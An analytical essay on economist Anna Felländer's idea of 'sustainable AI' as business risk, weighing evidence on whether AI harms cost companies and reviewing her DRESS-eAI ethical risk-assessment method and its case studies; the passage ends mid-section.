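# Anna Felländer's case for "sustainable AI": ethical risk as business risk

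## Who Anna Felländer is and what she means by "sustainable AI"

Anna Felländer is a Swedish economist who works on the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence. Since 2018 she has argued that when a company's AI harms people, for example by discriminating against them or intruding on their privacy, the company tends to lose customers, face legal trouble and damage its reputation. She concludes that boards should govern the ethics of AI much as they already govern sustainability, and she calls AI governed this way "sustainable AI". Other writers use the phrase to refer to AI's electricity consumption, which has little to do with her meaning.

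Felländer trained in economics, not computing. According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, she began her career in the Swedish government, where from 2002 to 2010 she worked as a macroeconomic analyst at the Ministry of Finance and as chief macroeconomic and financial market analyst in the crisis secretariat of the Prime Minister's Office. She spent the next six years at the bank Swedbank, where her posts included group chief economist, and became a senior adviser to Boston Consulting Group in October 2016. Two of her publications from 2016 and 2017 concern benefits of digital services that economic statistics leave out, such as the value bank customers get beyond what they pay. Her work on AI addresses a similar problem, the costs that company accounts leave out.

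In 2018 she founded the AI Sustainability Center in Stockholm with Elaine Weidman Grunewald, formerly head of sustainability at the telecoms company Ericsson. The Center started as a think tank that did research and consulting. Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, funded its research project from 2018 to 2021. *AI Sustainability Center (AISC)*, from KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, lists partners including Google Sweden, the telecoms operator Telia, several universities and the cities of Stockholm and Malmö. In 2021, according to AI Magazine's *anch.AI*, the Center turned to building software that companies use to assess the risks of their own AI. It took the name anch.AI and raised $2.1 million from investors, in a round that Tech.eu's *anch.AI* dates to January 2022. MarTech Series' *anch.AI, former AI Sustainability Center, Secures $2.1M in Seed Funding* reports that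 the researchers were moving to a new Research Institute for Sustainable AI under Ricardo Vinuesa of KTH.

The Canadian company Fairly AI later bought anch.AI, and the combined firm became Asenion. The announcement, Benhamou Global Ventures' *Fairly AI acquires Anch.AI to launch Asenion*, describes a method begun in 2016 and developed over nine years, which dates the sale to about 2025. Felländer is a co-founder of Asenion and runs its European office. A May 2026 press release from the Ethical AI Governance Group (EAIGG, 2026), an association of investors, executives and entrepreneurs, names her as head of its European arm. The group's founder, Anik Bose, is a partner at Benhamou Global Ventures, the fund that led anch.AI's 2022 funding round. Felländer has been selling a remedy for the problem she describes since 2021, and much of what has been published about her company comes from the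 company or its backers. Her argument may still be right, but it needs support from people without a financial interest in it.

### The argument of the 2018 essay

Felländer made the case for sustainable AI before she had a product, in *AI Sustainability* (2018), an essay subtitled "A new form of CSR" and written for Norway's Tinius Trust. The essay starts from what she calls a hidden trade agreement, in which customers hand over data about their behaviour and receive recommendations that save them time and money. Their data is the currency in this trade, and they can decide to spend it elsewhere.

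In her account, the law does not regulate the trade well enough. She welcomed the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, for giving people more control over their data, but she pointed to a problem that consent cannot solve. A customer may agree to share several sets of data that are harmless separately but together reveal something neither the customer nor the company foresaw. The customer then feels spied on, even though the company has broken no law.

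Hence the "moral licence to operate". No authority issues such a licence. It is the public's willingness to let a company go on using data and AI, and Felländer expected companies to earn it with an "AI sustainability strategy", as they had earlier sought goodwill through corporate social responsibility (CSR), the voluntary commitments to society that go beyond legal duties. She does not number her steps, but set out in order they run as follows:

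1. Organisations need AI to stay competitive, and AI needs data about customers.
2. Customers supply the data in exchange for personalised services, and they can stop supplying it.
3. AI systems that separate departments tune for profit and productivity, without common oversight, end up harming people, usually without anyone intending it.
4. The law lags behind the technology, so a company that merely complies will still have to answer for choices the law leaves open.
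5. As the media report more such harms, customers will demand openness about a company's ethical choices and will withdraw their data where they do not get it.
6. Algorithms with less data perform worse, so the company loses the advantage for which it adopted AI.
7. A company can prevent much of the harm, and keep its customers' trust, by setting ethical principles for all its AI and monitoring whether its systems keep to them.
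8. Boards should therefore adopt an AI sustainability strategy.

The argument depends most on premise 5, the withdrawal of data, because without it the harm in premise 3 affects only the people harmed. It is also the least supported premise. Felländer introduces it with "I believe" and cites no case of customers leaving. Her main corporate example, Amazon, is evidence against it. She names the company while complaining that few leaders in AI had been proactive about ethics, then credits its near-monopoly partly to its early access to customer data. She answers by predicting that tolerance for mistakes will fall as such companies move into sensitive fields like health, and enough time has passed to check that prediction.

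### What the word "sustainable" covers

In the essay, Felländer defines sustainability narrowly, as a company's long-term commitment to its customers to be open about its use of data and AI, answer for the results, and stick to its own ethical principles.

The promise is made to customers, but several people in Felländer's own examples are not customers of whoever built or bought the system. She mentions software that American courts used to predict reoffending and that wrongly flagged black defendants, who could not switch to another provider as customers might. The promise is also judged against the company's own principles. Felländer imagines a marketing chief who sees nothing wrong with advertising sugar to sugar addicts, and she objects that this may not fit the organisation's values. If it does fit them, the advertising meets the standard, provided the company is open about it and answers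 for it.

The Center's 2019 report defines sustainable AI more broadly, as an approach in which effects on people and society, good and bad, matter as much as commercial benefits or efficiency. In a joint interview with Weidman Grunewald for Telia, Felländer described AI sustainability as identifying, measuring and governing how AI spreads "in a broader ethical and social context". Both definitions cover everyone a system affects. They also require more than the business argument can justify, because a company that weighs harm to outsiders equally with profit has to act on it even when the harm will never cost the company anything. Felländer tends to combine moral and commercial motives. When anch.AI launched its platform, ESG News' *anch.AI Launches Ethical AI Governance Platform* quoted her as saying that ethical AI goes beyond avoiding legal and reputational risk and is "the right thing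 to do to gain trust".

*Sustainable AI* (Larsson, Anneroth and colleagues, 2019), the report just mentioned, is the most scholarly statement of the Center's programme. Six people from Lund and Linköping universities, the Karolinska Institute, Ericsson's research arm and the Center itself wrote it, with Felländer leading the project. It surveys existing knowledge through a quantitative analysis of the academic literature, a close look at medicine, telecoms and digital platforms, and a review of reports and studies under four headings (bias, accountability, malicious use, and transparency), which do not include energy use.

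Larsson and colleagues recommended a more focused effort on regulation, including better-informed regulators; research that crosses disciplines and involves business and the public sector; and more work on what makes people trust AI. The review of bias is the useful part for Felländer's argument because it gathers documented cases for premise 3, such as commercial face-analysis systems that misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. The recommendation on trust is more awkward for her. The report calls trust essential but lists how transparency and accountability affect it as something researchers still need to understand, whereas the essay of a year earlier had treated that link as settled.

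### Two other meanings of "sustainable AI"

Many writers use "sustainable AI" differently from Felländer. Some mean AI that serves environmental or social goals, such as forecasting crop failures or balancing a power grid. Others are concerned with the footprint of AI itself, including its electricity use, carbon emissions, mined materials and waste. A system can easily be sustainable in one of these three senses but not in another. For example, a flood-forecasting model serves a good goal but fails Felländer's test if it was trained on secretly collected location data. A shop's recommendation system passes her test if it is fully documented and honestly explained to customers, even if it runs on coal power and promotes unnecessary products.

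Felländer is also one of ten co-authors of a widely cited paper on AI and the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 goals and 169 narrower targets that the United Nations adopted in 2015. In *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*, Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2020) examined whether published evidence showed that AI could help or hinder each target. Acting as the experts, one or more co-authors searched the literature on a goal, another reviewed the result, and they discussed it until they agreed. They found that AI could help with 134 targets (79%) and hinder 59 (35%). These figures add up to 193, so at least 24 of the 169 targets fall under both. A 2019 preprint with the same title gave 128 and 58.

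A single published study was enough for a target to count in these numbers, which don't measure the size of any effect. When Vinuesa and colleagues weighted each link by the quality of its evidence, from 1 for rigorous and generalisable work down to 0.25 for theory or speculation, the share of targets helped fell to 71% and the share hindered to 23%. They also warned that researchers and industry have an interest in publishing good news, and that harms may take longer to show up.

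Vinuesa and colleagues observe that an AI application could advance the UN goals without fully meeting ethical guidelines for AI, and they call the ethical question "independent of the aims" of their article. This remark matters more than the paper's totals for understanding what "sustainable" means. The paper, which Felländer co-authored, separates the UN goals from AI ethics, while the name of her AI Sustainability Center encouraged people to merge them. The Center soon linked the two again. In *Regulating artificial-intelligence applications to achieve the sustainable development goals*, Goh and Vinuesa (2021) wrote about using AI to serve the UN goals and listed the Center among their affiliations.

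### The dispute over the label

The word "sustainable" is appealing and loosely defined, so it is easy to misuse. In *Beware of sustainable AI! Uses and abuses of a worthy goal*, Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel (2023), philosophers at RWTH Aachen University, argue that companies and governments have a motive to call a technology sustainable on weak grounds because the label wins them public acceptance. Under their four-part test, an AI system should advance both environmental and social ends, and people should build and run it in environmentally and socially sound ways. They call sustainability "thin" when a system meets only some of the conditions that apply to it and "thick" when it meets them all, and they reserve the label "sustainable" for the thick kind.

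Heilinger and colleagues do not discuss Felländer, but her definition of sustainable AI would be thin by their standard. The openness and accountability it calls for belong to the social side of how a company runs its AI. They welcome companies that improve on this, but add that the label "sustainable" still misleads if nobody asks what the AI is for.

They do criticise the paper on the UN goals, and they are right that it does not work out how progress on one target might undo progress on another. Their claim that it ignores AI's environmental and labour harms is too strong, since Vinuesa and colleagues discuss the energy demand and carbon footprint of data centres and warn that these could undermine climate goals. The criticism is fairer on toxic waste and labour in the supply chain.

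Felländer's usage has some merit. The standard account of sustainability, which Heilinger and colleagues also start from, has social and economic sides as well as an environmental one, so using the word in a social sense doesn't distort it. She stated her definition openly in 2018, before the current academic distinctions had settled. The thick standard also has a practical weakness. Its proponents accept that perhaps no existing AI system meets it, and a label that no system can earn gives a company no reason to choose the better of two systems.

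Still, the objection reveals a real weakness in Felländer's definition, because a company judged only by principles it wrote itself can award itself the label. Felländer seems to have seen this, since the same essay calls for standards and certificates for the sustainable use of AI. An outside standard would make her modest definition hard to abuse. Without one, it is the sort of claim that Heilinger and colleagues warn about.

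### What has changed since 2018

The word "sustainable" has become less prominent. The company dropped "sustainability" from its name when it became anch.AI, and it now uses phrases like "ethical AI governance" for its products. In Hyperight's *Leading the Human-Centric Shift*, an interview she gave as co-founder of Asenion, Felländer speaks of "responsible AI governance" and of making good AI universal. She still describes ethical risk there as a form of pollution for which the big technology companies take no responsibility, and she still holds that trust makes businesses strong. She also appeals to Nordic values, as the Center did when it described itself in 2019.

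Her view of the law has changed the most. In 2018 she argued that companies should act on their own because regulation lagged. She now presents the EU AI Act as a guide that helps European companies build business models people can trust. Premise 4 therefore needs rewriting, and the comparison with CSR is somewhat weaker, because commitments required by law are no longer voluntary.

She has also become more selective about what AI should be used for. The 2018 essay opens with the promise of personalised recommendations. In the interview with Hyperight, she wants AI to tackle the environmental crisis, disease and poverty, and is dismissive of yet another gaming or shopping experience. This brings her closer to the Aachen philosophers, who insist on judging ends as well as means, though she has not revised her definition to reflect the change.

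A new part of Felländer's case is European AI sovereignty, the idea that Europe should have its own AI capacity and not depend on foreign suppliers. She proposes large-scale investment that starts with small, open models, which she thinks would protect the public interest and encourage innovation. This proposal doesn't follow from any of the eight steps, which concern how a company behaves with whatever AI it uses. A European company can discriminate with a small open European model as easily as with a large American one. Open models may be easier for outsiders to inspect, which would help with accountability, but the case for sovereignty is mainly about industrial policy and political independence and needs its own arguments.

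## How harm to other people becomes a cost to the company

Felländer describes the harm done by AI in two ways that are hard to reconcile. As an economist, she calls it a negative externality, a cost that falls on other people rather than on whoever causes it. As a founder, she tells companies that the same harm is a risk to them. Benhamou Global Ventures quotes her warning that "ungoverned AI opens the door to costly ethical risks and legal breaches". But the harm is external only if the company doesn't pay for it, and in that case the company has no business reason to prevent it.

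Her usual comparison is with pollution. She spoke of "digital pollution" in an interview with the Swedish legal publisher Norstedts Juridik, and called the neglected risks a "dark cloud of pollution" at the 2021 Data Innovation Summit, according to TBTech's report of her talk, *Creating sustainable, trustworthy AI*. When a factory pours waste into a river, the price of its goods leaves out the losses of the people fishing downstream, so it pollutes more than it would if it had to compensate them. Making the factory pay through a tax, a fine or a court award is what economists call internalisation.

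In her 2021 talk, Felländer applied the same reasoning to lending. Companies give their algorithms sales and profit targets, and in pursuing them the algorithms make ethically loaded choices that the programmers never see. One of her examples was a system that grants credit to a man and refuses it to a woman with the same credit score. The refusal mainly hurts the woman, since the lender loses at most the profit on one good customer.

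Her two descriptions are compatible if the company bears the cost of the harm only some of the time. The harm is external when it happens, and it is a business risk to the extent that somebody may later make the company pay. According to the Data Innovation Summit outline, her talk would show how to avoid "costly legal, financial, and reputational risks", which are three ways the company could end up paying. These overlap, since a fine also lowers the share price, so anyone adding them up has to avoid counting the same loss twice.

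### Fines, lawsuits and forced redesign

Harm to other people becomes a cost to the company most directly through the law. When a regulator or court finds that a system broke a rule, the company has to pay a fine or damages, or change the system. Felländer's first concern for companies in the outline of another Data Innovation Summit session was the "costly legal and financial consequences" of the coming EU law.

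The EU AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including breaches of the rules for "high-risk" systems such as credit scoring and recruitment software.

The Act's high-risk duties are not yet in force. TBTech's report of the 2021 talk gave 2024 as the expected date, but the Digital Omnibus, an EU amending law of 2026, has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. So the part of the Act closest to Felländer's lending example cannot yet cost a lender money, although data protection and anti-discrimination law already apply.

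Facebook's face recognition is a complete example of the legal route. In 2021 a court approved a $650 million settlement of a privacy case in Illinois, and eight months later Facebook's parent company, Meta, shut the system down. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites the shutdown among several improvements that followed pressure from regulators, courts or the press. In 2019 Facebook had also agreed to pay $100 million to settle a case brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator. The offence was misleading investors about the risk that others would misuse its users' data, so the penalty was for harm to shareholders rather than harm to users.

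Discrimination is harder to bring to court because the victims often cannot see it. The OECD's *Study Finds Racial Bias in AI Hiring Algorithms* (2026), a machine-written entry in its incident monitor, summarises Stanford-led research on hiring software used by large American employers. The researchers found that the algorithms, particularly those of the vendor Pymetrics, systematically disadvantaged Black and Asian applicants. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, so finding the pattern takes a study of many applications.

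Ordinary discrimination lawsuits suggest how much this matters. *Workplace discrimination lawsuits against U.S. public corporations* (Dougal, Griffin and Hutton, 2026) examines federal complaints against 1,681 companies from 1999 to 2018. Half of the complaints concerned dismissal and only 3% concerned hiring. The median plaintiff had worked at the company for five years, long enough to see how it treated other people. Few of these cases can have involved AI, but outsiders have the same difficulty seeing how a company treats other people when it uses AI, and software that nobody outside the company can inspect probably makes it harder.

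### Reputation

In 2018 Felländer expected scandals to make customers withhold their data, which would leave companies with worse algorithms. More recently she has stressed the reward for good behaviour. In Scandinavian MIND's *The ethics of AI (with Anna Felländer)* (2025), she said she wanted companies to tell customers, "Choose us because we are responsible."

Either version requires customers to know what a company does with AI, to care about it, and to have an alternative. Felländer has cast doubt on two of these conditions. She told Norstedts Juridik that the platform economy makes it hard for consumers to opt out, that they have no alternative when Facebook makes a mistake, and that they know too little about how companies use their data. She argued that companies must therefore take responsibility, but the same facts remove much of the commercial pressure on them to do so.

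Poorly informed customers can also punish the wrong company. *Algorithmic Fairness and Service Failures* presents a model in which consumers cannot check companies' algorithms and learn about the companies from people around them. Rumours of bias can then spread about a company whose algorithm is fair, and under some conditions the public believes it is less fair than a company whose algorithm is biased. The model includes a watchdog that can correct such beliefs, which supports Felländer's call for outside standards more than it supports relying on customers.

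Her comparison with pollution can be tested more directly, because economists have measured what pollution costs the polluter. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, used an event study, which compares a company's share price around a piece of news with what the wider market would predict. They then subtracted fines, damages and clean-up costs from the fall in the company's market value. Anything left over would be the reputational penalty, the business that investors expect the company to lose because people trust it less.

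*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* found that companies' market value fell by about as much as their legal penalties, and fell more where the penalties were larger, which left almost no loss to attribute to reputation. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and the first press reports of an allegation cut share values by 1.69% on average. In the cases with known penalties, the penalties averaged 2.26% of the company's market value and the share loss averaged 0.62%.

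Brady, Evans and Wehrly repeated the analysis on more recent cases in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (2019). They found smaller falls in share prices and, again, no significant reputational penalty on average. The original sample ended before social media, which might have made customers and investors less forgiving, but the later evidence doesn't show this. Legal penalties had grown in money terms but shrunk relative to the value of the companies.

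Mirova notes that in earlier work by the same economists on fraud, by contrast, lost reputation made up more than 90% of the cost to companies. Fraud victims trade with the company, so they can stop trading or demand better terms, whereas people who live beside a polluted river may never have bought anything from the factory.

AI harms some people who can take their business away from the company and others who can't. If a bank leaks its customers' data, they can move their accounts. If its scoring model wrongly turns down a loan applicant, she may have no account to move. Job applicants are even further removed from the vendor of hiring software, which sells to employers. Other customers could leave in sympathy, as Felländer expects, but the pollution studies suggest that investors don't expect this.

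### Lost sales and falling share prices

Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, ran an event study of 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The failures reduced the companies' value, more so at small companies and in recent years. This supports Felländer's general claim and her prediction that tolerance for mistakes would fall. But the loss was largest for inaccurate systems, followed by unsafe ones and breaches of privacy, and smallest for unfair systems. Unfairness often affects people the company has turned away, so paying customers are less likely to notice it than inaccuracy.

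In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) found a much larger short-term share loss, averaging 21.04%. I don't think a board should give this figure any weight, because they studied only five American companies and one very bad case could account for much of the average.

The best evidence for Felländer concerns what investors fear. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) compared American companies outside the technology sector after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They used ESG scores, which rate how well a company handles environmental, social and governance matters. Over about two weeks, companies with low scores did 4 percentage points worse than those with high scores, after controlling for how much each stood to gain from AI. The difference came mainly from the social part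 of the score, especially privacy and data security. In a smaller test, low-scoring companies also fell behind in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and concern about AI safety rose.

Analysts did not lower their earnings forecasts for the low-scoring companies. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors wanted a higher return for holding shares that might suffer a rare but severe loss, which makes it more expensive for these companies to raise money. Investors got that return in 2023 and 2024. Among companies with high exposure to AI, a portfolio that bought the lowest-scoring fifth and bet against the highest-scoring fifth gained about 55%. The result would look the same if the losses investors feared had mostly not happened, and two years is too short to tell the explanations apart.

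McLemore and Mihov (2025), in *AI and Operational Losses*, used confidential supervisory data on large American banking groups and found that groups investing more in AI had higher operational losses per dollar of assets. The extra losses came from fraud by outsiders, system failures and problems with clients. These are harms to the bank and to its own customers, who are again the people best placed to make the bank pay.

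Surveys of managers give far higher numbers. In a survey run by the consulting and accounting firm EY (2025), 99% of 975 senior executives in 21 countries reported financial losses from AI-related risks, and 64% reported losses above $1 million. EY, which sells advice on managing such risks, put the average loss at $4.4 million. Insurance Journal's *Responsible AI Deployment Linked to Better Business Outcomes* (2025) reports that the most common risks were breaking AI regulations (57%), setbacks to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). On average, only 12% of the executives could pick the right controls for five AI risks, so they probably could not attribute losses to AI with much precision. The published figures also do not separate losses caused by harm to other people from losses on projects that merely went wrong.

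### The harms that companies report to investors

Annual reports can show which harms companies regard as costly. American law requires listed companies to tell investors about material risks, those that a reasonable investor would consider important. If harm to other people regularly cost these companies money, their reports should include it as a risk.

Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved, before and after each incident. In half of the cases, the company never disclosed that type of risk. Companies disclosed the risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. In one case, independent Turkish news sites lost 60–80% of their traffic, and revenue with it, after changes to Google's search algorithms. Google's parent company, Alphabet, listed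 no risk of that kind.

Discrimination and privacy, Felländer's main concerns, fall in between. Companies left more than half of these incidents undisclosed over the whole period, but in the group of risks that includes both, the undisclosed share fell from 76% before 2024 to 30% since. This helps her argument, although even a general warning about biased AI counted as disclosure. The researchers also looked at what companies reported, not what they paid, so some of the undisclosed harms may have been expensive.

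### A worked example

Suppose a lender has an annual turnover of €500 million, and its scoring model wrongly rejects creditworthy applicants from one group. The figures are invented. The rejections cost the applicants €3 million, and repairing the model would cost the lender €1 million. If the fault comes to light, the lender pays a €15 million fine and loses €20 million in profit as customers leave. The fine is 3% of turnover, the most the AI Act would allow for breaching its rules on high-risk systems for a company of this size.

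If *p* is the chance of exposure, the lender's expected loss is *p* × €35 million. This comes to €0.7 million at a 2% chance and €1.4 million at 4%. The repair saves the lender money only if *p* is above 1/35, or about 2.9%.

The applicants' €3 million appears nowhere in this calculation. If the harm were ten times as large, the lender would make the same decision. What matters to the lender is the chance of exposure and the routes by which exposure costs it money:

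| What exposure costs the lender | Loss if exposed | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine and lost profit | €35 million | 2.9% |
| Lost profit only, because the fine does not apply yet | €20 million | 5% |
| Fine only, because customers stay | €15 million | 6.7% |

At a 4% chance of exposure, the repair is worth its cost only in the first case. The decision is therefore reversed if the AI Act's high-risk duties are postponed, or if customers who were never harmed stay loyal.

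Even when the repair saves the lender money, its incentive to prevent harm is too weak. At a 4% chance of exposure, it would spend up to €1.4 million to prevent €3 million of harm, so it would turn down a repair costing €2 million. It might also prefer to hide the fault. If spending €0.2 million on secrecy halved the chance of exposure to 2%, the lender's total expected cost would be €0.9 million, less than the €1 million repair. Hiding the fault would violate Felländer's definition of sustainable AI, which requires openness, but the financial calculation alone favors it.

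The example assumes that the lender cares only about average losses and that the repair removes the risk completely. A cautious board might pay for the repair even if the chance of exposure were 2%, because losing €35 million in one year would hurt. The harder problem is that nobody knows the real chance. Oxford Economics' *Mapping the unknown* points out that companies describe their AI risks in generic terms and that public incident databases rely on crowdsourcing and inconsistent standards. People can therefore choose the estimate that supports the decision they want, such as 4% for a consultant who favors the repair or 2% for a manager who opposes it.

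### The objection from self-interest

The lender facing a 2% chance illustrates the main objection to Felländer's approach, which is that a business case protects people only when harming them is expensive. It often leaves out the people least able to protect themselves, because they have no business to take elsewhere and cannot prove what happened.

In a press release carried by MarTech Series, Felländer replies that ethical AI is also "the right thing to do" in order "to gain trust among stakeholders and clients". Clients' trust is itself a business asset, so this is still largely a business reason. Her next sentence gives a better reply, that organisations must be accountable for their use of AI beyond what compliance requires. That duty would apply to the lender at 2% as much as at 4%, but it is a moral claim that doesn't follow from the economic argument. A board that accepted the duty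 would repair the model without calculating the chance of exposure, but otherwise it would still have no financial reason to act at 2%.

In the 2018 essay, Felländer had a more practical answer. She wanted companies to replace profit and productivity as the goals of their AI, or to combine them with economic, social and environmental goals and with equality and diversity. A lender that did this would count the applicants' €3 million and pay for the repair whatever the chance of exposure. It would also bear a cost that less scrupulous competitors avoid, which is why economists don't usually rely on goodwill to control pollution.

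Allmendinger and colleagues conclude, as the pollution comparison suggests, that public authorities should hold companies to account, for instance through fines, for harms that don't yet cost them anything. Those harms would then become financial risks. Felländer now welcomes the EU's rules and told Scandinavian MIND that startups benefit from the clarity the rules provide. Another advantage of rules is that they also bind the lender's competitors.

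## How ethical risk is assessed inside an organisation

The lender in the worked example already knew that its model was faulty. Most organisations would first have to find out whether theirs was, and Felländer assumes in her seventh premise that they can. The AI Sustainability Center set out to give them a method. Brown (2019), in *New Global Hub Helps Companies Avoid the Ethical Pitfalls of AI*, reported that developing a risk-assessment framework would be one of the center's first tasks, and quoted Weidman Grunewald as saying that there was "nothing really out there" to help companies.

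The Center called its method DRESS-eAI, the Data-driven Risk Assessment Methodology for Ethical AI. Felländer, Rebane and colleagues (2022) described it in *Achieving a Data-Driven Risk Assessment Methodology for Ethical AI*, published in the journal *Digital Society*. An organisation uses it to examine one AI system at a time, look for ways the system could harm people, and make someone responsible for dealing with each. The steps follow ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, so staff who manage other risks should find them familiar.

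### Eight risks and four root causes

The team began with the 2019 literature review by Larsson and colleagues, and concluded from it that the field concentrated on technical risks and neglected organisational ones. After several rounds of expert comment, they settled on eight risks, each paired with a right: privacy intrusion, amplified discrimination, violation of autonomy, social exclusion, harm to physical safety, harm to information security, misinformation, and denial of access to public services. In a later interview with Norstedts Juridik, Felländer listed six risks, leaving out information security and access to public services, and widened safety to include psychological harm.

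To find the root causes of these risks, which they call "pitfalls", the team held seminars, panels and round tables in Stockholm over several years from 2018. Eighteen organisations took part, among them Google Sweden, Ericsson, Human Rights Watch and the Swedish Tax Agency. The published list of participants adds up to 103 experts, if nobody appears in it twice. They agreed on four pitfalls:

- **Misuse or overuse of data.** The system intrudes on people's privacy, or somebody uses it for a purpose its makers did not intend.
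- **Bias of the creator.** Developers build their own values into the system, knowingly or not, or do not understand how it will behave on a larger scale.
- **Immature data and AI.** Developers have trained the system too little, or on unrepresentative data.
- **Data bias.** The data do not accurately reflect reality "or the preferred reality".

Under the last definition, even accurate data can be biased. In her 2018 essay, Felländer gave the example of recruitment AI that favours men for chief executive because most past chief executives were men. The records are correct, but the organisation may not want to repeat the pattern in them.

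The experts also agreed on four "fundamentals", the minimum an organisation needs to avoid the pitfalls. Accountability means justifying decisions to the people who deal with the system. Governance means having policies and continuously checking that staff carry them out. Explainability means users and others affected can understand the system's decisions without technical knowledge. Transparency means somebody can trace how the system reached a decision and, if it does harm, find the cause.

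The pitfalls predate the experts' consensus. Felländer's essay of January 2018 discusses the risks of AI under the headings "Misuse of Data and AI", "The bias of the creator", "Immature AI" and "Machine bias", and Brown found the Center using nearly the same list a year later. Felländer and colleagues do not cite the essay. The experts may well have improved the definitions, but if they started from Felländer's list, their agreement is weaker evidence for the categories. The researchers also sent the themes to 20 groups of experts for "independent perspectives", but they drew these groups from the organisations that had taken part. The 2021 preprint's account of the exercises does not mention this check.

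### From a question to a remedy

An assessment has six phases:

| Phase | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| A. Scoping | Workshops, and surveys about the organisation and the system | A description of the system, its purpose and the people it affects |
| B. Risk scan | Staff answers to more than 150 questions | A profile of exposure to the pitfalls and progress on the fundamentals |
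| C. Risk assessment | The profile, discussed by staff from several departments | Harmful scenarios, ranked by likelihood and severity |
| D. Mitigation | The highest-ranked scenarios | Measures against them, each with a named owner |
| E. Stakeholder engagement | The planned measures | Feedback from people affected, and a revised plan if needed |
| F. Review | A repeat of the scan | A record of what has changed, and recommendations |

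Each question in the scan is tagged with a pitfall, a fundamental and the role of the person who should answer it, such as a lawyer, a programmer or the manager whose department will use the system. The possible answers are "yes", "in progress", "not sure" and "no". An organisation can also match the questions to its own ethical principles and see where its practice falls short of them. This comparison does not test whether the principles are good enough, and Felländer's definition of sustainability has the same weakness.

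One published question is "Have you tested model results for fairness with respect to different affected groups?" It is tagged with data bias, governance and the technical role. A pilot project by Sweden's Gender Equality Agency and anch.AI suggests what could happen if the answer is "no". Their *AI och jämställdhet i statlig förvaltning* ("AI and gender equality in public administration") describes applying the method to Tax Agency software that sorts the notes people add to their tax returns into about 50 subjects, so that each note reaches the right official.

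A "no" from the programmer would count as a weakness in governance and as exposure to data bias. At the workshop, staff would then ask what could go wrong. In the pilot, they thought that women and men might write differently, so the software might sort one sex's notes less accurately, a risk that would fall under amplified discrimination. The team would rate the risk's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high. Sending a note to the wrong official may only cause a delay, but the project also considered letting the software mark some notes as needing no action. A mistake could then mean that nobody reads the note, so the severity rating should rise.

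The remedies in the pilot included selecting training data more carefully and checking how the software's results differ between women and men. The guide also advises agencies to decide in advance how large a difference they will accept. Once the owner of the measure has run the checks, the programmer can answer "yes" in the repeat scan.

That "yes" would mean that somebody had run a test, whatever the result. Software that misdirected 2% of men's notes and 6% of women's would get the same answer as software that misdirected 2% of both. Felländer and colleagues acknowledge that DRESS-eAI does not itself measure bias in training data or in a system's results. An organisation can use it to find out which tests are missing, which is useful, but still has to run them and act on the results.

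The order of the phases is also a weakness. People who depend on a system may know of risks that no department has considered, but feedback from those affected arrives in phase E, after the organisation has chosen the scenarios and remedies. The guide describes involving outsiders and end users as important, but it also places this after the choice of remedies. Felländer and colleagues admit that meaningful involvement is hard to achieve. The free online version of their method does not support the whole of phase E, and the pilot merged the phase into the final report.

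### The two case studies

Felländer and colleagues report on two applications of the method, without naming the organisations. In the first, a deep-learning model estimated how far jobseekers were from the labour market, using 64 input variables drawn from data such as education, language skills and the state of the labour market. Fixed rules then assigned each person to one of three categories, and a caseworker could change the assignment. The main early concern was discrimination against groups such as foreign-born women.

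The assessment found a risk of bias from the data and from the system's creators, as well as weak accountability and governance. Staff prioritised nine scenarios that they considered likely and that could have severe effects on people and society. The organisation changed the caseworkers' screens to prevent misuse of the model's results, wrote statements of the system's purpose, and introduced ways of explaining its results after deciding who needed which explanation. It also set up a permanent group on ethical AI. According to Felländer and colleagues, the organisation could then extend the system's use.

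None of these changes deals directly with the original concern. Felländer and colleagues report no comparison of the model's errors for foreign-born women with its errors for other jobseekers, before or after the assessment. They say the organisation needed an approach to fairness for its future AI systems. The organisation may have made this comparison without the paper reporting it, but on the published evidence, it got permission to expand before anyone had shown that the system treated people equally.

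The second system, which was still an idea, would select transactions on online marketplaces for review as possible tax fraud. The assessment found that the organisation had no clear strategy for ethical AI, no systematic way to detect the risks, nobody accountable for them and no ability to monitor its AI systems. A year later it had a policy and a plan for a steering committee. Felländer and colleagues do not say whether the organisation built the system, so this case can show only that it was better prepared.

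The team also revised the questionnaire after working with clients. The first case led it to add a role for the manager whose department uses the system, because many of the risks came from poor instructions to that department or poor cooperation with it. The team also reworded questions that people had misunderstood. One was whether the organisation had an automated process for checking data. The team meant it to reveal a lack of human oversight, but respondents did not read it that way. These revisions make the answers more reliable, but they cannot show whether the questionnaire covers the most serious risks.

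### Independent research on the employment service's system

The first organisation was probably Arbetsförmedlingen, the Swedish Public Employment Service, and the second was probably the Swedish Tax Agency. In a company press release carried by MarTech Series, the Tax Agency's AI strategist calls anch.AI a partner of three years, and the employment service's chief digital officer says it helps the agency "prepare and audit our AI". Arbetsförmedlingen had earlier announced a three-year partnership with the AI Sustainability Center to apply the Center's framework. These statements fit the case studies but do not confirm that the agencies are the ones in the paper.

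Researchers with no role in anch.AI's assessment have also studied the employment service's system. *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, by Alexander Berman of the University of Gothenburg, examines the tool that the agency introduced in 2020 to decide who may join Prepare and Match, a programme in which outside providers help people find work. A neural network estimates each person's chance of having a job within six months. The tool then uses fixed thresholds to combine this estimate with the time the person has been unemployed, and classifies them as "too near to the job market", "suitable" or "too far away".

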